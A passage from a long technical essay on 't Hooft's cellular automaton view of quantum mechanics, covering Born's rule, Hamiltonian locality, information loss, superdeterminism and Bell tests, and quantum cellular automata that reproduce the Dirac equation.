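A permutation moves probabilities from state to state without changing them. If the cogwheel is equally likely to be on tooth 0 or tooth 1, then one step later it is equally likely to be on tooth 1 or tooth 2. 't Hooft uses this to account for Born's rule. The probabilities of the final outcomes are the probabilities of the initial states that lead to them, so if the rule holds at the start of an experiment, it holds at the end. But he assumes the rule at the start, when he defines templates, and he admits that using the square there is "a fairly arbitrary choice". The argument therefore shows that Born's rule is consistent with determinism, but doesn't explain why initial states have the right probabilities.

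A measurement seems to collapse a superposition into a single outcome, but the Schrödinger equation never produces such a collapse. In Erwin Schrödinger's thought experiment, a cat's life depends on a quantum event, and according to the equation the cat ends up in a superposition of dead and alive. 't Hooft replies that the experiment began in a single ontological state, which leads either to a dead cat or to a live one. The experimenter writes down a superposition because nobody knows which ontological state it was.

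This only works if large objects are definite at the ontological level. 't Hooft argues for this by comparing a planet with empty space. Suppose the data in a tiny volume of the planet have a probability $1 - \varepsilon$ of matching those in a similar volume of vacuum. The probability that $M$ such volumes all match is then $(1-\varepsilon)^M \approx e^{-\varepsilon M}$. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million and $M$ is a billion, this is $e^{-1000}$. One can therefore tell from the ontological data whether the planet is there, and 't Hooft extends this conclusion to pointers, cats and everything else we call classical.

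The argument assumes that $\varepsilon$ is greater than zero, which is not guaranteed. In the cogwheel model, the four energy states are perfectly distinguishable by quantum standards, yet each gives every tooth a probability of 1/4, so their distributions over the ontological states are identical. 't Hooft has to assume that the distributions for dead and live cats differ, and he can't check this because he has no ontological description of matter. He must also answer Bell's theorem, which he does by accepting superdeterminism, the view that experimenters' choices are correlated with the hidden states of the particles they measure.

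### The lowest energy and locality

The most serious technical problem is that the automaton's Hamiltonian has no natural lowest energy. The step $U$ fixes each energy only up to multiples of $2\pi/\delta t$, because adding such a multiple leaves $e^{-iE\,\delta t}$ unchanged, so the energies lie on a circle. Real matter needs a lowest energy state to be stable. 't Hooft explains that without one, the slightest disturbance would let any state split into two separate parts, one with more energy than before and one with negative energy.

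We can simply declare that all energies lie between 0 and $2\pi/\delta t$. The Hamiltonian is then, apart from a correction for the lowest state,

$$H\,\delta t = \pi - i\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{n}\left(U^n - U^{-n}\right).$$

But $U^n$ advances the automaton by $n$ steps, in which effects can travel $n$ cells. The Hamiltonian therefore links distant cells directly, and the factor $1/n$ weakens these links only slowly as $n$ grows. In known physics, by contrast, the Hamiltonian is a sum of local terms, each involving only a small neighbourhood.

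If we suppress all terms beyond roughly $n = R$, a state with $E\,\delta t = \omega$ appears to have the energy $\omega + 2/(R\omega)$. The error is largest near the bottom of the ladder, where all the physics we know takes place. To keep it small compared with $\omega$, $R$ must be much larger than $1/\omega^2$. A proton's energy is about $10^{-19}$ of the Planck energy, so if each step takes one Planck time, $R$ has to be far above $10^{38}$. A signal moving at the speed of light travels more than a kilometre in that many steps, so this Hamiltonian would have to link cells over at least that distance to get the energy of a single proton right.

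't Hooft also builds a Hamiltonian from local terms by splitting each step into two alternating half-steps and combining them in an infinite series. However, the series may not converge, and the resulting Hamiltonian may have no lowest energy. It is hard to construct a Hamiltonian that is local and also has a lowest energy, though either property is easy to get alone.

't Hooft has a partial solution for fermions, particles such as electrons that cannot share a state. Paul Dirac faced a similar problem when his 1928 equation for the electron allowed negative energies, and he proposed that electrons fill all the negative levels in empty space. 't Hooft likewise fills the lower half of the cogwheel's energy levels. The vacuum is then in the middle of these levels, where a suitable series converges quickly. He has no equally good method for bosons, such as photons, which can share a state.

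Interacting particles are a further difficulty. 't Hooft found a deterministic description of an idealised massless, non-interacting neutrino. Its beables are a direction, a spin that points forwards or backwards, and the position of an infinite flat sheet that moves in that direction at the speed of light. He doesn't know how such sheets could interact locally and deterministically. Even with a rule for this, he would again use a series that might not converge. He points out that the series of ordinary quantum field theory don't converge either, yet they give answers more precise than any experiment. Experiments have confirmed those answers, but they haven't confirmed any from his series.

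't Hooft hopes that gravity will help, because a theory of gravity also needs an energy that is both local and bounded from below. He also questions whether the quantum description has to be local if the underlying automaton is local. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2017), he said that some of his opponents found the loss of locality inexcusable but that it didn't worry him. But the locality of quantum field theory is well tested, so he still has to explain where it comes from.

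### Information loss and the holographic bound

Everything so far assumes a reversible rule, but 't Hooft thinks the true rule may destroy information. He gives an example with five states:

```
4 → 5 → 1 → 2 → 3
        ↑       │
        └───────┘
```

States 3 and 5 both lead to state 1, so the step has no inverse and its matrix isn't unitary. 't Hooft therefore puts states in the same class if they become the same state after the same number of steps. States 3 and 5 form one class, 2 and 4 form another, and 1 is alone. The classes follow each other in a cycle of three, which is an ordinary cogwheel. Each class then counts as one basic state of the quantum theory. This method gives even Life a unitary description, in which an empty grid and a grid with one live cell are the same quantum state.

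If this is right, Fredkin's law of conservation of information is unnecessary at the lowest level. The quantum laws would look reversible even though the underlying rule was not. 't Hooft suggests that this could explain why time has a direction on large scales, although Margolus's counting argument explains the growth of disorder without requiring information loss.

Information loss is attractive mainly because it could reconcile the automaton with the holographic bound. Stephen Hawking's work on black holes implies that a black hole holds roughly one bit for each Planck-sized patch of its surface. Packing ever more matter into a region eventually produces a black hole, so no region can hold more information than a black hole that fills it. The maximum therefore grows with the region's surface area, whereas the capacity of a grid grows with its volume. A grid with one bit per Planck volume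 would hold about $10^{105}$ bits in a sphere with a radius of one metre, but the bound allows only about $10^{70}$.

't Hooft proposes that information in the interior gradually disappears, while the data at the surface remain accessible and determine the equivalence class. Counting classes instead of configurations could then give the right number. The idea is appealing, but he has no rule that behaves this way. His detailed models are all reversible, because the mathematics of information loss is much harder.

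### Later models

According to *Multipartite Cellular Automata and the Superposition Principle* (2016), nearly all deterministic models with quantum features are special cases that do not extend easily to interactions and relativity. Later work has tried to extend them.

't Hooft (2020), in *Fast Vacuum Fluctuations and the Emergence of Quantum Mechanics*, addressed the evenly spaced energy ladders, which real atoms and particles don't show. His model has slow states, which stand for everything we can observe, and one fast cogwheel for each slow state. When cogwheels $i$ and $j$ reach two chosen teeth at the same moment, the system jumps from slow state $i$ to $j$ or from $j$ to $i$. If the wheels have 101 and 103 teeth, this happens once every 10,403 steps.

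The ladders now belong to the fast wheels, and 't Hooft assumes that their energy spacing is far too large for any laboratory to excite them. The wheels then stay in their lowest state, in which every tooth is equally likely. Averaging over the teeth replaces the rare, definite jumps with a weak, continuous coupling between the slow states:

$$H_{ij} = \pm\frac{\pi}{2}\,\frac{\sigma}{L_i L_j}.$$

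Here $L_i$ and $L_j$ are the numbers of teeth, and $\sigma$ is one of the Pauli matrices, which describe the basic ways to couple two quantum states. By adding jumps at other teeth, 't Hooft can imitate almost any Hamiltonian, except that the relative strengths must be rational numbers.

The averaged Hamiltonian is an approximation, and not a very accurate one in the simplest case. With a single pair of chosen teeth and all starting positions equally likely, the probability that the jump has happened rises steadily to 25% after a quarter of the full cycle. The averaged Hamiltonian gives $\sin^2(\pi/8)$, or about 15%. The two probabilities agree halfway through the cycle and at the end, but not in between.

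't Hooft also discusses an objection based on the two-slit experiment, in which particles produce an interference pattern with dark bands where none arrive. A programmer who simulates this in a classical automaton can record which slit each particle used. Particles that went through one slit should show no interference, so adding the two groups together should leave no dark bands. 't Hooft replies that selecting the particles from one slit also selects particular starting positions of the fast wheels, so the wheels are no longer evenly distributed and the usual quantum prediction for one slit doesn't apply. A physical observer could not make this selection because it would take too much energy. The reply is coherent, but it depends entirely on the wheels staying in their lowest state, and 't Hooft himself would like a more precise justification for restricting the total energy. The model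 also doesn't explain relativity or the other continuous symmetries.

Elze (2025), in *The Dirac Equation, Mass and Arithmetic by Permutations of Automaton States*, started from a known equation and looked for an automaton that obeys it. In one dimension of space, the equation for a massless particle describes values that move left or right without changing, which an automaton can easily copy. Mass mixes the two kinds of value. With the mass set to 1 in lattice units, Elze's discrete version of Dirac's equation is

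$$L_{t+1}(k) = L_t(k+1) - R_t(k), \qquad R_{t+1}(k) = R_t(k-1) + L_t(k).$$

An automaton that works by permutations can only rearrange things, so Elze had to find a way to add by rearranging. He replaced each site with a ring of two-valued cells. Exactly one cell in the ring is "up", and its position stands for a whole number. To add 3, the automaton turns the ring three places. Elze calls the whole arrangement a "Necklace of Necklaces".

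This yields Dirac's equation as an equation for a classical field, in one dimension and without forces between particles. It doesn't explain why the squares of the field's values should be probabilities. The sum of the squares doubles at every step in these discrete equations, while the continuous equation keeps it constant. Elze shares 't Hooft's general view but points out that no deterministic model yet produces the vacuum fluctuations on which 't Hooft relies. He suggests that quantum theory might arise "by mistake", because experiments can determine a Hamiltonian only approximately, and one that differs slightly from that of a permutation will usually create superpositions.

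Christof Wetterich, a physicist at Heidelberg, has gone further with interactions. In his probabilistic automata, the rule is deterministic and only the starting configuration is uncertain. Each cell is either occupied or empty, which matches the behaviour of fermions. In 2020 he constructed an automaton equivalent to a version of the Thirring model, a theory of interacting fermions in one dimension of space. This shows that interactions as such do not rule out the approach, but it has not yet been extended to the three-dimensional world, with its photons and other bosons.

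The cogwheel mathematics is equally compatible with a very different reading. *The quantum-classical bipartite universe and the logical emergence of ħ* (Chilla, 2026) treats 't Hooft's automaton as an ideal classical clock in the observer's surroundings. Its ticks mark the times of measurements on a separate quantum system, and Planck's constant comes from the clock's properties. This reading needs neither hidden variables nor superdeterminism, but it assumes that the world divides into a classical observer and a quantum object, which is the division 't Hooft wanted to explain.

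### A limit on quantum computers

Peter Shor proved in 1994 that a quantum computer could factor large numbers exponentially faster than any known classical method. If the world is a classical automaton, a classical computer could in principle simulate everything in it, including quantum computers. 't Hooft therefore predicts that no quantum computer will outperform a classical computer with one memory site per Planck volume (or per Planck-sized patch of surface) and one operation per Planck time. He expects that factoring a number with millions of digits will remain impossible unless someone finds a much better classical algorithm. He says that a quantum computer that did it without such an algorithm would falsify his theory.

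The limit is very high. A cubic metre of a Planck-scale computer would perform more than $10^{147}$ operations per second, or more than $10^{113}$ if only its surface counts. Factoring one of the 617-digit numbers used in much of today's internet encryption takes roughly $10^{35}$ operations with the number field sieve, the standard classical method, so a quantum computer that broke this encryption would not refute 't Hooft. Factoring a million-digit number using this method would take more than $10^{600}$ operations, too many even for a Planck-scale computer as large and as old as the observable universe.

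By late 2026, no quantum computer had come close to passing that test. Shor's algorithm would need millions of reliable qubits for it, and early demonstrations factored numbers such as 15 and 21. Quantum computers have done better at artificial sampling problems. In December 2024, Google reported that its 105-qubit Willow chip had completed one such task in less than five minutes, and estimated that a leading supercomputer would need $10^{25}$ years. The supercomputer would perform about $10^{50}$ operations in that time, which is still far below 't Hooft's limit. Willow's error rate also fell as Google used more physical qubits to protect each unit of data, which weakened 't Hooft's doubt that engineers could correct errors in qubits.

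In 2020, 't Hooft also questioned whether Shor's algorithm would work for large numbers. But Shor's proof uses only the ordinary rules of quantum mechanics, so if the algorithm fails on a machine with enough reliable qubits, those rules must fail too. Such a failure would be hard to reconcile with 't Hooft's claim that his automaton reproduces quantum mechanics exactly. His fast-wheel model avoids the conflict only by using one cogwheel for every quantum state. For 300 qubits, that means $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$, cogwheels, which is the exponential growth that Feynman ruled out. 't Hooft hopes that later models will need far fewer wheels, but a model with few enough to avoid this growth would bring back the limit on quantum computers.

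## Bell's theorem and the price of a local deterministic world

In the cogwheel model, a classical automaton imitates the mathematics of a single quantum system. Bell's theorem makes a pair of particles measured far apart a harder test. In 1969 John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt put Bell's argument into the form that most experiments use, called CHSH after their initials.

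### The CHSH inequality

A source sends one particle to Alice and one to Bob, who are far apart. In each run, Alice sets her instrument to $a$ or $a'$, and Bob sets his to $b$ or $b'$. Each instrument gives +1 or −1. After many runs they work out $E(a,b)$, the average product of their results when the settings were $a$ and $b$. It is 1 if the results always agree, −1 if they always differ, and 0 if they agree half the time. They do the same for the other pairs of settings and calculate

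$$S = E(a,b) + E(a,b') + E(a',b) - E(a',b').$$

Suppose that each result depends only on the setting at that station and on hidden variables $\lambda$ that the particles bring with them. Then $\lambda$ fixes four numbers: the results $A$ and $A'$ that Alice would get with her two settings, and the results $B$ and $B'$ that Bob would get with his. For any $\lambda$,

$$AB + AB' + A'B - A'B' = A(B + B') + A'(B - B').$$

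If $B$ and $B'$ are equal, the first bracket is ±2 and the second is 0. If they are opposite, the first is 0 and the second is ±2. The total is therefore always 2 or −2, so its average lies between −2 and 2. Each run measures only one of the four products, but if $\lambda$ has the same distribution for all four pairs of settings, then $S$ equals this average and cannot exceed 2.

The same limit applies to a game. Alice and Bob win a run if their results agree, unless the settings are $a'$ and $b'$, in which case they win if the results differ. If all four pairs of settings are equally common, Alice and Bob can win at most 75% of the runs with hidden variables of this kind.

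Quantum mechanics predicts stronger correlations for entangled photons, whose joint state does not reduce to a separate state for each. The settings are the angles of two polarising filters, and a photon counts as +1 if it passes and −1 if it doesn't. For a suitable entangled pair, $E(a,b) = \cos 2(a-b)$.

With the angles 't Hooft uses, $a = 22.5°$, $a' = -22.5°$, $b = 0°$ and $b' = 45°$, three of the pairs differ by 22.5° and have a correlation of cos 45°, or about 0.71. The pair $a'$ and $b'$ differs by 67.5° and has a correlation of about −0.71. The result is $S = 2\sqrt2$, or about 2.83, and a win rate of about 85%. Boris Tsirelson proved in 1980 that no quantum state can give a larger $S$, although arithmetic alone would allow $S = 4$.

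### Which assumption an automaton can give up

Apart from the idea that each measurement has a single result, the derivation makes three assumptions:

- Locality: Alice's setting and result have no influence on Bob's result, and vice versa.
- Determinism: $\lambda$ and the local setting together fix each result. This assumption is only a convenience, because the bound also holds if they fix only the probabilities at each station.
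- Measurement independence: $\lambda$ has the same distribution whatever the settings are, or $\rho(\lambda \mid a,b) = \rho(\lambda)$.

An ordinary cellular automaton is deterministic by construction. It is also local, because effects spread by a limited number of cells per step, so Alice's choice cannot reach a distant Bob before he has his result. The update rule does not guarantee measurement independence, which also depends on which starting configurations are likely. If experiments find $S > 2$, anyone who models the world as such an automaton must therefore reject measurement independence, a position physicists call superdeterminism.

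Determinism alone does not violate measurement independence. In a deterministic world, the state of everything at an earlier time fixes the settings, but $\lambda$ describes only the particles. Ciepielewski, Okon and Sudarsky (2020) point out in *On Superdeterministic Rejections of Settings Independence* that the part of the world $\lambda$ describes may be unrelated to the part that fixes the settings. They retell a story by Shimony, Horne and Clauser in which the two parts are correlated. A dishonest manufacturer programs two instruments to display invented results, and the experimenters, persuaded by their assistants, use the settings that go with those results. The data violate the inequality, although every influence in the story is local.

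### The experiments

Early experiments found $S > 2$ but left loopholes. If the stations are too close together, a signal could carry one setting to the other station before the measurement there ends. If the detectors miss many particles, the ones they catch may not be typical. *Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins* (Hensen, Bernien and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment that closed both loopholes at once. It used electrons in two diamonds 1,280 metres apart, a distance that light takes 4.27 microseconds to cover. Within that time, random number generators chose the settings and both stations finished measuring. A third station signalled when the electrons were entangled, so the team could count every such run. In 220 hours they recorded 245 runs and found $S = 2.42 \pm 0.20$. Under the three assumptions, the probability of a violation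 this large was at most 3.9%.

Two groups working with photons followed less than three months later, according to *Loophole-free Bell test using electron spins in diamond* (2016). They collected far more data and reduced the corresponding probability to less than one in a million.

These experiments relied on random number generators for measurement independence. In 2018 another team set its filters by the colour of light that had left quasars, the bright centres of distant galaxies, at least 7.78 billion years earlier. It found a violation of Bell's inequality by 9.3 standard deviations, though it had to assume that the photons it detected were a fair sample. According to Sen and Valentini (2020), in *Superdeterministic hidden-variables models I*, the experiment shares only about 4% of the space-time volume of its past with the emission of the light. A common cause would have to lie in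 that 4%. But if the correlation was already present in the initial conditions of the universe, it needs no common cause, and the experiment hardly constrains it.

The BIG Bell Test took its settings from about 100,000 people playing a video game, and the results again violated the inequality. Hossenfelder and Palmer (2019), in *Rethinking Superdeterminism*, object that no such test can establish measurement independence, since a violation only shows that at least one assumption is false. This is correct, but the tests make a superdeterministic explanation more demanding, because it now has to cover settings chosen by quasar light and video game players as well as by random number generators.

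### How little dependence would suffice

The required dependence is surprisingly small by one measure. Hall (2010), in *Local deterministic model of singlet state correlations based on relaxing measurement independence*, gives a model that one can check by hand. It has four hidden states, and each avoids one pair of settings:

| Hidden state | $A$ | $A'$ | $B$ | $B'$ | Never occurs with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
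| 1 | + | + | + | + | $a', b'$ |
| 2 | + | − | + | + | $a', b$ |
| 3 | + | + | + | − | $a, b'$ |
| 4 | + | − | − | + | $a, b$ |

In the game above, each state would lose only for the one pair of settings that never occurs with it, so Alice and Bob win every run and $S = 4$.

To get a smaller violation, Hall adds a fifth state that can occur with any settings and always gives +1. For each pair of settings, the three permitted states from the table each have probability $p$, and the fifth has probability $1 - 3p$. Then $S = 2 + 6p$, which reaches $2\sqrt2$ when $p$ is about 0.14. Changing the settings then shifts only 14% of the probability from some hidden states to others, which Hall describes as a 14% reduction in measurement independence. He also found a model that reproduces the quantum predictions for all measurement directions with the same reduction. If $\lambda$ may depend on only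 one experimenter's setting, the reduction rises to 41%, as Banik, Gazi and colleagues calculated in *Optimal free-will on one side in reproducing the singlet correlation* (2012). Measured as information, the dependence in Hall's model is less than 1/15 of a bit, according to *The significance of measurement independence for Bell inequalities and locality* (2015).

However, a weak dependence may still be implausible, because it has to appear no matter how the experimenters choose their settings. Dropping measurement independence also permits stronger correlations than quantum mechanics allows. In *The Bell Experiment, Monadically* (2026), simulated local instruments reach $S = 4.000$ when the hidden variable can depend on the settings. A superdeterministic theory therefore also has to explain why $S$ does not exceed $2\sqrt2$ in nature.

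### 't Hooft's mice

't Hooft has tried to make superdeterminism less strange. One of his critics imagined that Alice and Bob each carry a mouse in a cage and choose their measurement settings by whether the number of droppings is odd or even. Under superdeterminism, the state of an atom that emits two photons would have to be correlated in advance with how the mice will digest their food.

't Hooft worked out what correlation this would take. In his simple model, both photons have the same definite polarisation angle $c$. Alice gets +1 if $c$ is within 45° of her filter's angle $a$, and −1 otherwise, and the same goes for Bob and $b$. The model gives exactly the quantum correlations if $c$ has the probability density

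$$W(c \mid a,b) = \tfrac12\,\big|\sin(4c - 2a - 2b)\big|.$$

He calls this the mouse dropping function. If the filters are at 22.5° and 0°, for example, the density is zero at 11.25°, halfway between them. If Alice's mouse leaves one more dropping and she turns her filter to −22.5°, the density is zero at −11.25° instead. Any two of the three angles are independent, but all three together are correlated. Three coins could behave the same way if they always showed an even number of heads but were otherwise random.

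't Hooft explains the correlation with his ontology conservation law. Ontological states, the definite states the world can really be in, evolve only into other ontological states, and superpositions evolve only into superpositions. Alice's result is definite, so the photons must have been in an ontological state from the beginning. In *The Ontology Conservation Law as an Alternative to the Many World Interpretation* (2019), 't Hooft argues that if Alice had chosen another setting, the whole world would have been in a different ontological state, with a different past and different photons. It is therefore a mistake to imagine changing her setting while the photons stay the same.

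He traces the correlations to a shared past. Even quasars on opposite sides of the sky share a past with the atom if the early universe went through inflation, a period of extremely rapid expansion. He also points out that distant parts of a system can be correlated without any signal passing between them at the time, as density fluctuations in a liquid near its critical point are. But he admits that the correlations would have to be huge, because aliens elsewhere might be using the same quasars for their own experiments.

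### Why a shared past is not enough

The conservation law cannot explain the violation by itself, because it holds in every reversible automaton, including those in which $S$ never exceeds 2. If all configurations of a finite reversible automaton are equally likely at the start, they stay equally likely at every step, because the rule permutes them. The contents of separate regions are then always independent, so the photons are independent of the devices that will choose the settings, however much past they share, and $S$ cannot exceed 2. 't Hooft concedes in his lecture slides that with equal probabilities a change in Alice's settings would not affect the atom, but he replies that some ontological states may be more probable than others.

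Reversibility doesn't force the photons to change with Alice's setting either. In Fredkin's second-order rule and Margolus's block rule, differences spread no faster backwards in time than forwards. Suppose we change Alice's setting at a time and place that no signal from the emission could have reached, then run the world back to the moment of emission. Only cells around Alice differ, and the photons are the same as before. Whether the photons are correlated with Alice's setting therefore depends on the probabilities of the starting configurations.

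An orderly initial state can correlate distant regions, but complicated dynamics usually makes such correlations undetectable. Ciepielewski and colleagues imagine many frictionless pool tables, each with 16 balls, where the games start identically except for the direction of the white ball. The total energy of the balls is always the same on every table, but someone who watches only two of the balls would soon find no detectable correlation between them. In a Bell experiment, the photons and the setting devices are like those two balls, and the rest of the universe is like the other 14. An unknown mechanism might preserve the correlation, so the argument isn't a proof, but it puts the burden on the superdeterminist to find such a mechanism.

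### The charge of fine-tuning

Bell thought that superdeterminism would require separate parts of the world to be "conspiratorially entangled". Sen and Valentini quantified this objection in *Superdeterministic hidden-variables models II* (2020). They suppose that Alice and Bob each have $N$ devices, such as dice, coins and computers, and that every device outputs a setting in every run. Each experimenter then picks one device and uses its output. In general, $\lambda$ could have a different distribution for every combination of outputs and picks, and there are $N^2 2^{2N}$ combinations. With two devices each, there are 64 combinations but only four pairs of settings.

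In real experiments, the results depend on the settings, not on the devices that chose them. A superdeterministic model must therefore make 16 distributions give the same statistics for each pair of settings, although nothing in its general structure requires this. Sen and Valentini define a measure of fine-tuning that is 0 for one device and positive for two or more, and that approaches its maximum of 1 as the number of devices $N$ grows. A non-local theory avoids the problem because only the final setting influences the distant result.

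A superdeterminist may reject the measure's assumption that every distribution of $\lambda$ is possible in principle, so Sen and Valentini give another argument. In the models proposed so far, $\lambda$ is correlated only with the devices that the experimenters actually use. The starting conditions must therefore match their choice of devices in every run, which takes $2\log_2 N$ bits if each experimenter has $N$ devices and all choices are equally likely. With 16 devices each, this is 8 bits per run, about 100 times the dependence on the settings themselves in an efficient model. Hall's small number counts only the dependence on the settings, so it leaves out most of the coincidence.

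Ciepielewski and colleagues show that the starting conditions need not be complicated. They begin with pilot-wave theory, a deterministic but non-local theory in which a wave guides particles. They then put a complete copy of the theory's universe at every point of space. Each copy evolves on its own and determines only whether there is matter at its own point. If all the copies start out identical, the model reproduces every prediction of quantum mechanics without any influence between points.

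They don't recommend the model. Its points never interact, so it is unclear how an observer made of them could learn anything about the outside world. The same trick works for any deterministic non-local theory, even one with signals faster than light, which suggests that this kind of locality means little. They argue that each of 't Hooft's cells would also have to hold information about the entire universe, because nobody can know in advance which particles will become entangled, whereas a cell in an ordinary automaton has only a few possible states.

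### Whether superdeterminism undermines experiment

Researchers running a drug trial assume that the coin flips assigning patients to groups are unrelated to the patients' health. Shimony, Horne and Clauser warned that doubting such assumptions would "essentially dismiss all results of scientific experimentation". The philosopher Tim Maudlin compares superdeterminists to a tobacco lobbyist who says the coin flips in an animal trial happened to put all the cancer-prone mice in the smoking group.

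Hossenfelder and Palmer reply that an assumption that works in classical systems may not hold in quantum ones. Researchers can randomise patients repeatedly and check that the groups are alike, but Bell's assumption concerns what the same particles would have done under settings that nobody used, which no experiment can check directly. This answers the claim that superdeterminism must make all experiments worthless, but a theory still has to explain why the assumption fails only in quantum experiments. The model with a universe at every point explains this, because its hidden correlations become visible only when particles are entangled. 't Hooft's automaton has no comparable explanation yet.

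Hossenfelder and Palmer also deny that fine-tuning is unscientific in itself. They judge a theory by whether it lets us calculate results more simply than by listing the data. They add that two worlds that differ only in the millionth digit of a random number may seem close, even though the laws of nature allow only one. This argument is hard to apply to an ordinary automaton, where every starting configuration is allowed, so changing one cell always gives another possible world. To use it, 't Hooft would need a further law about which starting configurations are allowed.

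Hance and Hossenfelder (2022), in *Bell's theorem allows local theories of quantum mechanics*, stress that the experiments don't prove nature is non-local. They show that if nature is local, measurement independence must fail, and there is no independent evidence that it holds for quantum systems. The logic is sound, but the same experiments fit a non-local world equally well, and they call for new experiments that could distinguish the two. They also consider free will irrelevant to the dispute, as do Sen and Valentini, and Ciepielewski and colleagues. Measurement independence is a statement about statistics, and it can hold even if physical law determines every human choice.

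### The missing automaton

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have presented a cellular automaton whose ordinary dynamics produces the quantum correlations. Such a demonstration would need a local rule with fairly few states per cell, a simple account of which starting configurations are likely, and patterns that choose settings, measure particles and find $S = 2\sqrt2$.

't Hooft comes closest to claiming success in *Explicit construction of Local Hidden Variables for any quantum theory* (2021). He argues that deterministic models with very fast hidden variables can approximate any quantum theory as closely as we like, and that classical systems can have the statistical correlations that Bell assumed to be absent. But by Bell's theorem, if influences in these models are local and the starting conditions leave the settings independent of the particles, $S$ cannot exceed 2, however fast the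 variables move. To exceed 2 with local influences, the starting conditions would have to correlate the settings with the particles in the right way, and he has not derived these correlations from a simple law.

Other work has widened the options without supplying a specific automaton. Weinstein (2008), in *Nonlocality without nonlocality*, constructed two local theories that violate measurement independence and respect special relativity, but he only conjectured that such theories could reproduce quantum phenomena. *From statistical dependence to the space of possible superdeterministic theories* (2025) challenges the common view that superdeterminism requires determinism and fine-tuned initial conditions. Maiezza (2026), in *Universal Emergence of Bosonic and Fermionic Algebras in a Deterministic Proper-Time Framework*, starts from a reversible deterministic update and groups together configurations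 that observers cannot tell apart. This yields the basic algebraic relations of bosonic and fermionic quantum fields, but Maiezza does not specify the update rule, so there is not yet a definite automaton in which to run a Bell experiment.

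## Quantum cellular automata and the equations of particle physics

Bell's theorem restricts automata whose cells always have definite states. A quantum cellular automaton keeps the lattice, the discrete steps and the local rule, but its cells are quantum systems that need not have definite states. A cell can be a qubit, for example, which can be in a superposition of 0 and 1, and distant cells can be entangled. The rule is a unitary operation that is the same everywhere and lets effects spread at most a fixed number of cells per step. In practice, the rule is a circuit of small quantum gates, each acting on neighbouring cells, that repeats across space and time.

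't Hooft uses classical cells because he wants to explain quantum mechanics, whereas quantum cellular automata assume it and so violate Bell's inequality as standard quantum mechanics does. They might instead explain why particles obey the particular equations they do. They are also useful for simulation. Wilson's lattice gauge theory usually replaces real time with imaginary time, and a rival method divides space into cells but leaves time continuous. Bakircioglu and Arrighi (2026) point out in *Non-abelian quantum cellular automata* that a quantum cellular automaton treats space and time alike and is already a program for a quantum computer.

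### A walk in one dimension

With only one particle, a quantum cellular automaton reduces to a quantum walk. The particle has a position $n$ on a line of cells and an internal state, R or L. In each step, the R part of its state moves one cell to the right and the L part one cell to the left, and then the rule mixes R and L by an angle $m$. If $R_t(n)$ and $L_t(n)$ are the amplitudes at cell $n$ after $t$ steps, then

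$$R_{t+1}(n) = \cos m\, R_t(n-1) - i \sin m\, L_t(n+1),$$

$$L_{t+1}(n) = \cos m\, L_t(n+1) - i \sin m\, R_t(n-1).$$

The mixing is unitary, so the total probability stays at one, unlike the sum of the squares in Elze's whole-number version.

Each change of direction multiplies the amplitude by $-i\sin m$, and each step without one multiplies it by $\cos m$. Suppose $m$ is 45° and the particle starts at cell 0 in state R. Two routes lead to cell 1 and state L after three steps, one with a single change of direction and one with three. Their amplitudes are $-i/\sqrt8$ and $i/\sqrt8$, which cancel, so the particle is never in that cell and state after three steps. A classical random walker would be there a quarter of the time.

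To relate energy to momentum, we try a wave with $R_t(n) = A e^{i(kn-\omega t)}$ and $L_t(n) = B e^{i(kn-\omega t)}$, where $k$ is the momentum and $\omega$ the energy in lattice units. The two equations become

$$e^{-i\omega}\begin{pmatrix} A \\ B \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos m\, e^{-ik} & -i\sin m\, e^{ik} \\ -i\sin m\, e^{-ik} & \cos m\, e^{ik} \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} A \\ B \end{pmatrix}.$$

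The determinant of this matrix is $\cos^2 m + \sin^2 m = 1$, so its two eigenvalues are $e^{-i\omega}$ and $e^{i\omega}$. Their sum, $2\cos\omega$, must equal the sum of the diagonal entries, $2\cos m\cos k$. Therefore

$$\cos\omega = \cos m\,\cos k.$$

For small values, $\cos x \approx 1 - x^2/2$. Substituting this on both sides and dropping the tiny term $m^2k^2/4$ gives

$$\omega^2 \approx k^2 + m^2,$$

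which is Einstein's relation between energy, momentum and mass in units where the speed of light is 1. The mixing angle plays the part of the mass. If it is zero, the particle never turns around and travels at one cell per step.

The approximation gets worse as the wavelength gets shorter. When $k$ and $m$ are both 0.1, the exact energy is 0.1413 and Einstein's formula gives 0.1414. When both are 1, the exact energy is 1.27 and the formula gives 1.41. For an electron on a lattice with Planck-sized cells, $m$ would be about $4 \times 10^{-23}$.

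The walk reproduces the one-dimensional Dirac equation itself, not just its energies. For small $k$ and $m$, one step multiplies the internal state by approximately $1 - i(k\sigma_z + m\sigma_x)$, where $\sigma_z$ and $\sigma_x$ are Pauli matrices and $k\sigma_z + m\sigma_x$ is Dirac's Hamiltonian. The error in each step is proportional to the square of the step's length, so the total error over a fixed time shrinks as the steps get shorter, as Gupta and Short (2026) explain in *Fermion Doubling in Dirac Quantum Walks*.

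### Electrons and light in three dimensions

Brun and Mlodinow (2025), in *Quantum Electrodynamics from Quantum Cellular Automata*, divide each step into three moves, one along each axis. For every axis $j$, a projector $P_j^+$ picks out the internal states that move forward and $P_j^-$ those that move backward. A lattice cannot look the same in all directions, so they demand only that it have no preferred axis. A particle that is certain to move forward along $x$, for example, must be equally likely to move forward or backward along $y$. In symbols, for any two different axes,

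$$P_i^{\pm} P_j^{+} P_i^{\pm} = P_i^{\pm} P_j^{-} P_i^{\pm} = \tfrac12 P_i^{\pm}.$$

Let $D_j = P_j^+ - P_j^-$, which is +1 for forward states and −1 for backward ones. Under the condition, $D_y$ averages to zero in every state with a definite direction along $x$. $D_y$ can therefore only turn forward-$x$ states into backward-$x$ states and vice versa, so $D_xD_y = -D_yD_x$. The same holds for the other pairs. Mass comes from a matrix $Q$ that swaps forward and backward on all three axes, so $QD_j = -D_jQ$ for every $j$.

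Four matrices that square to 1 and anticommute in this way need an internal space of at least four dimensions. In four dimensions they are the matrices of the Dirac equation, up to a change of basis. For long waves the Hamiltonian is

$$H = k_xD_x + k_yD_y + k_zD_z + mQ.$$

When we square $H$, the cross terms cancel in pairs and leave $H^2 = k_x^2 + k_y^2 + k_z^2 + m^2$, which does not depend on the direction of the momentum. Dirac chose anticommuting matrices in 1928 to obtain this formula. Brun and Mlodinow get such matrices from a condition on how a particle moves around a lattice, though they also choose the three-move structure and how $Q$ acts.

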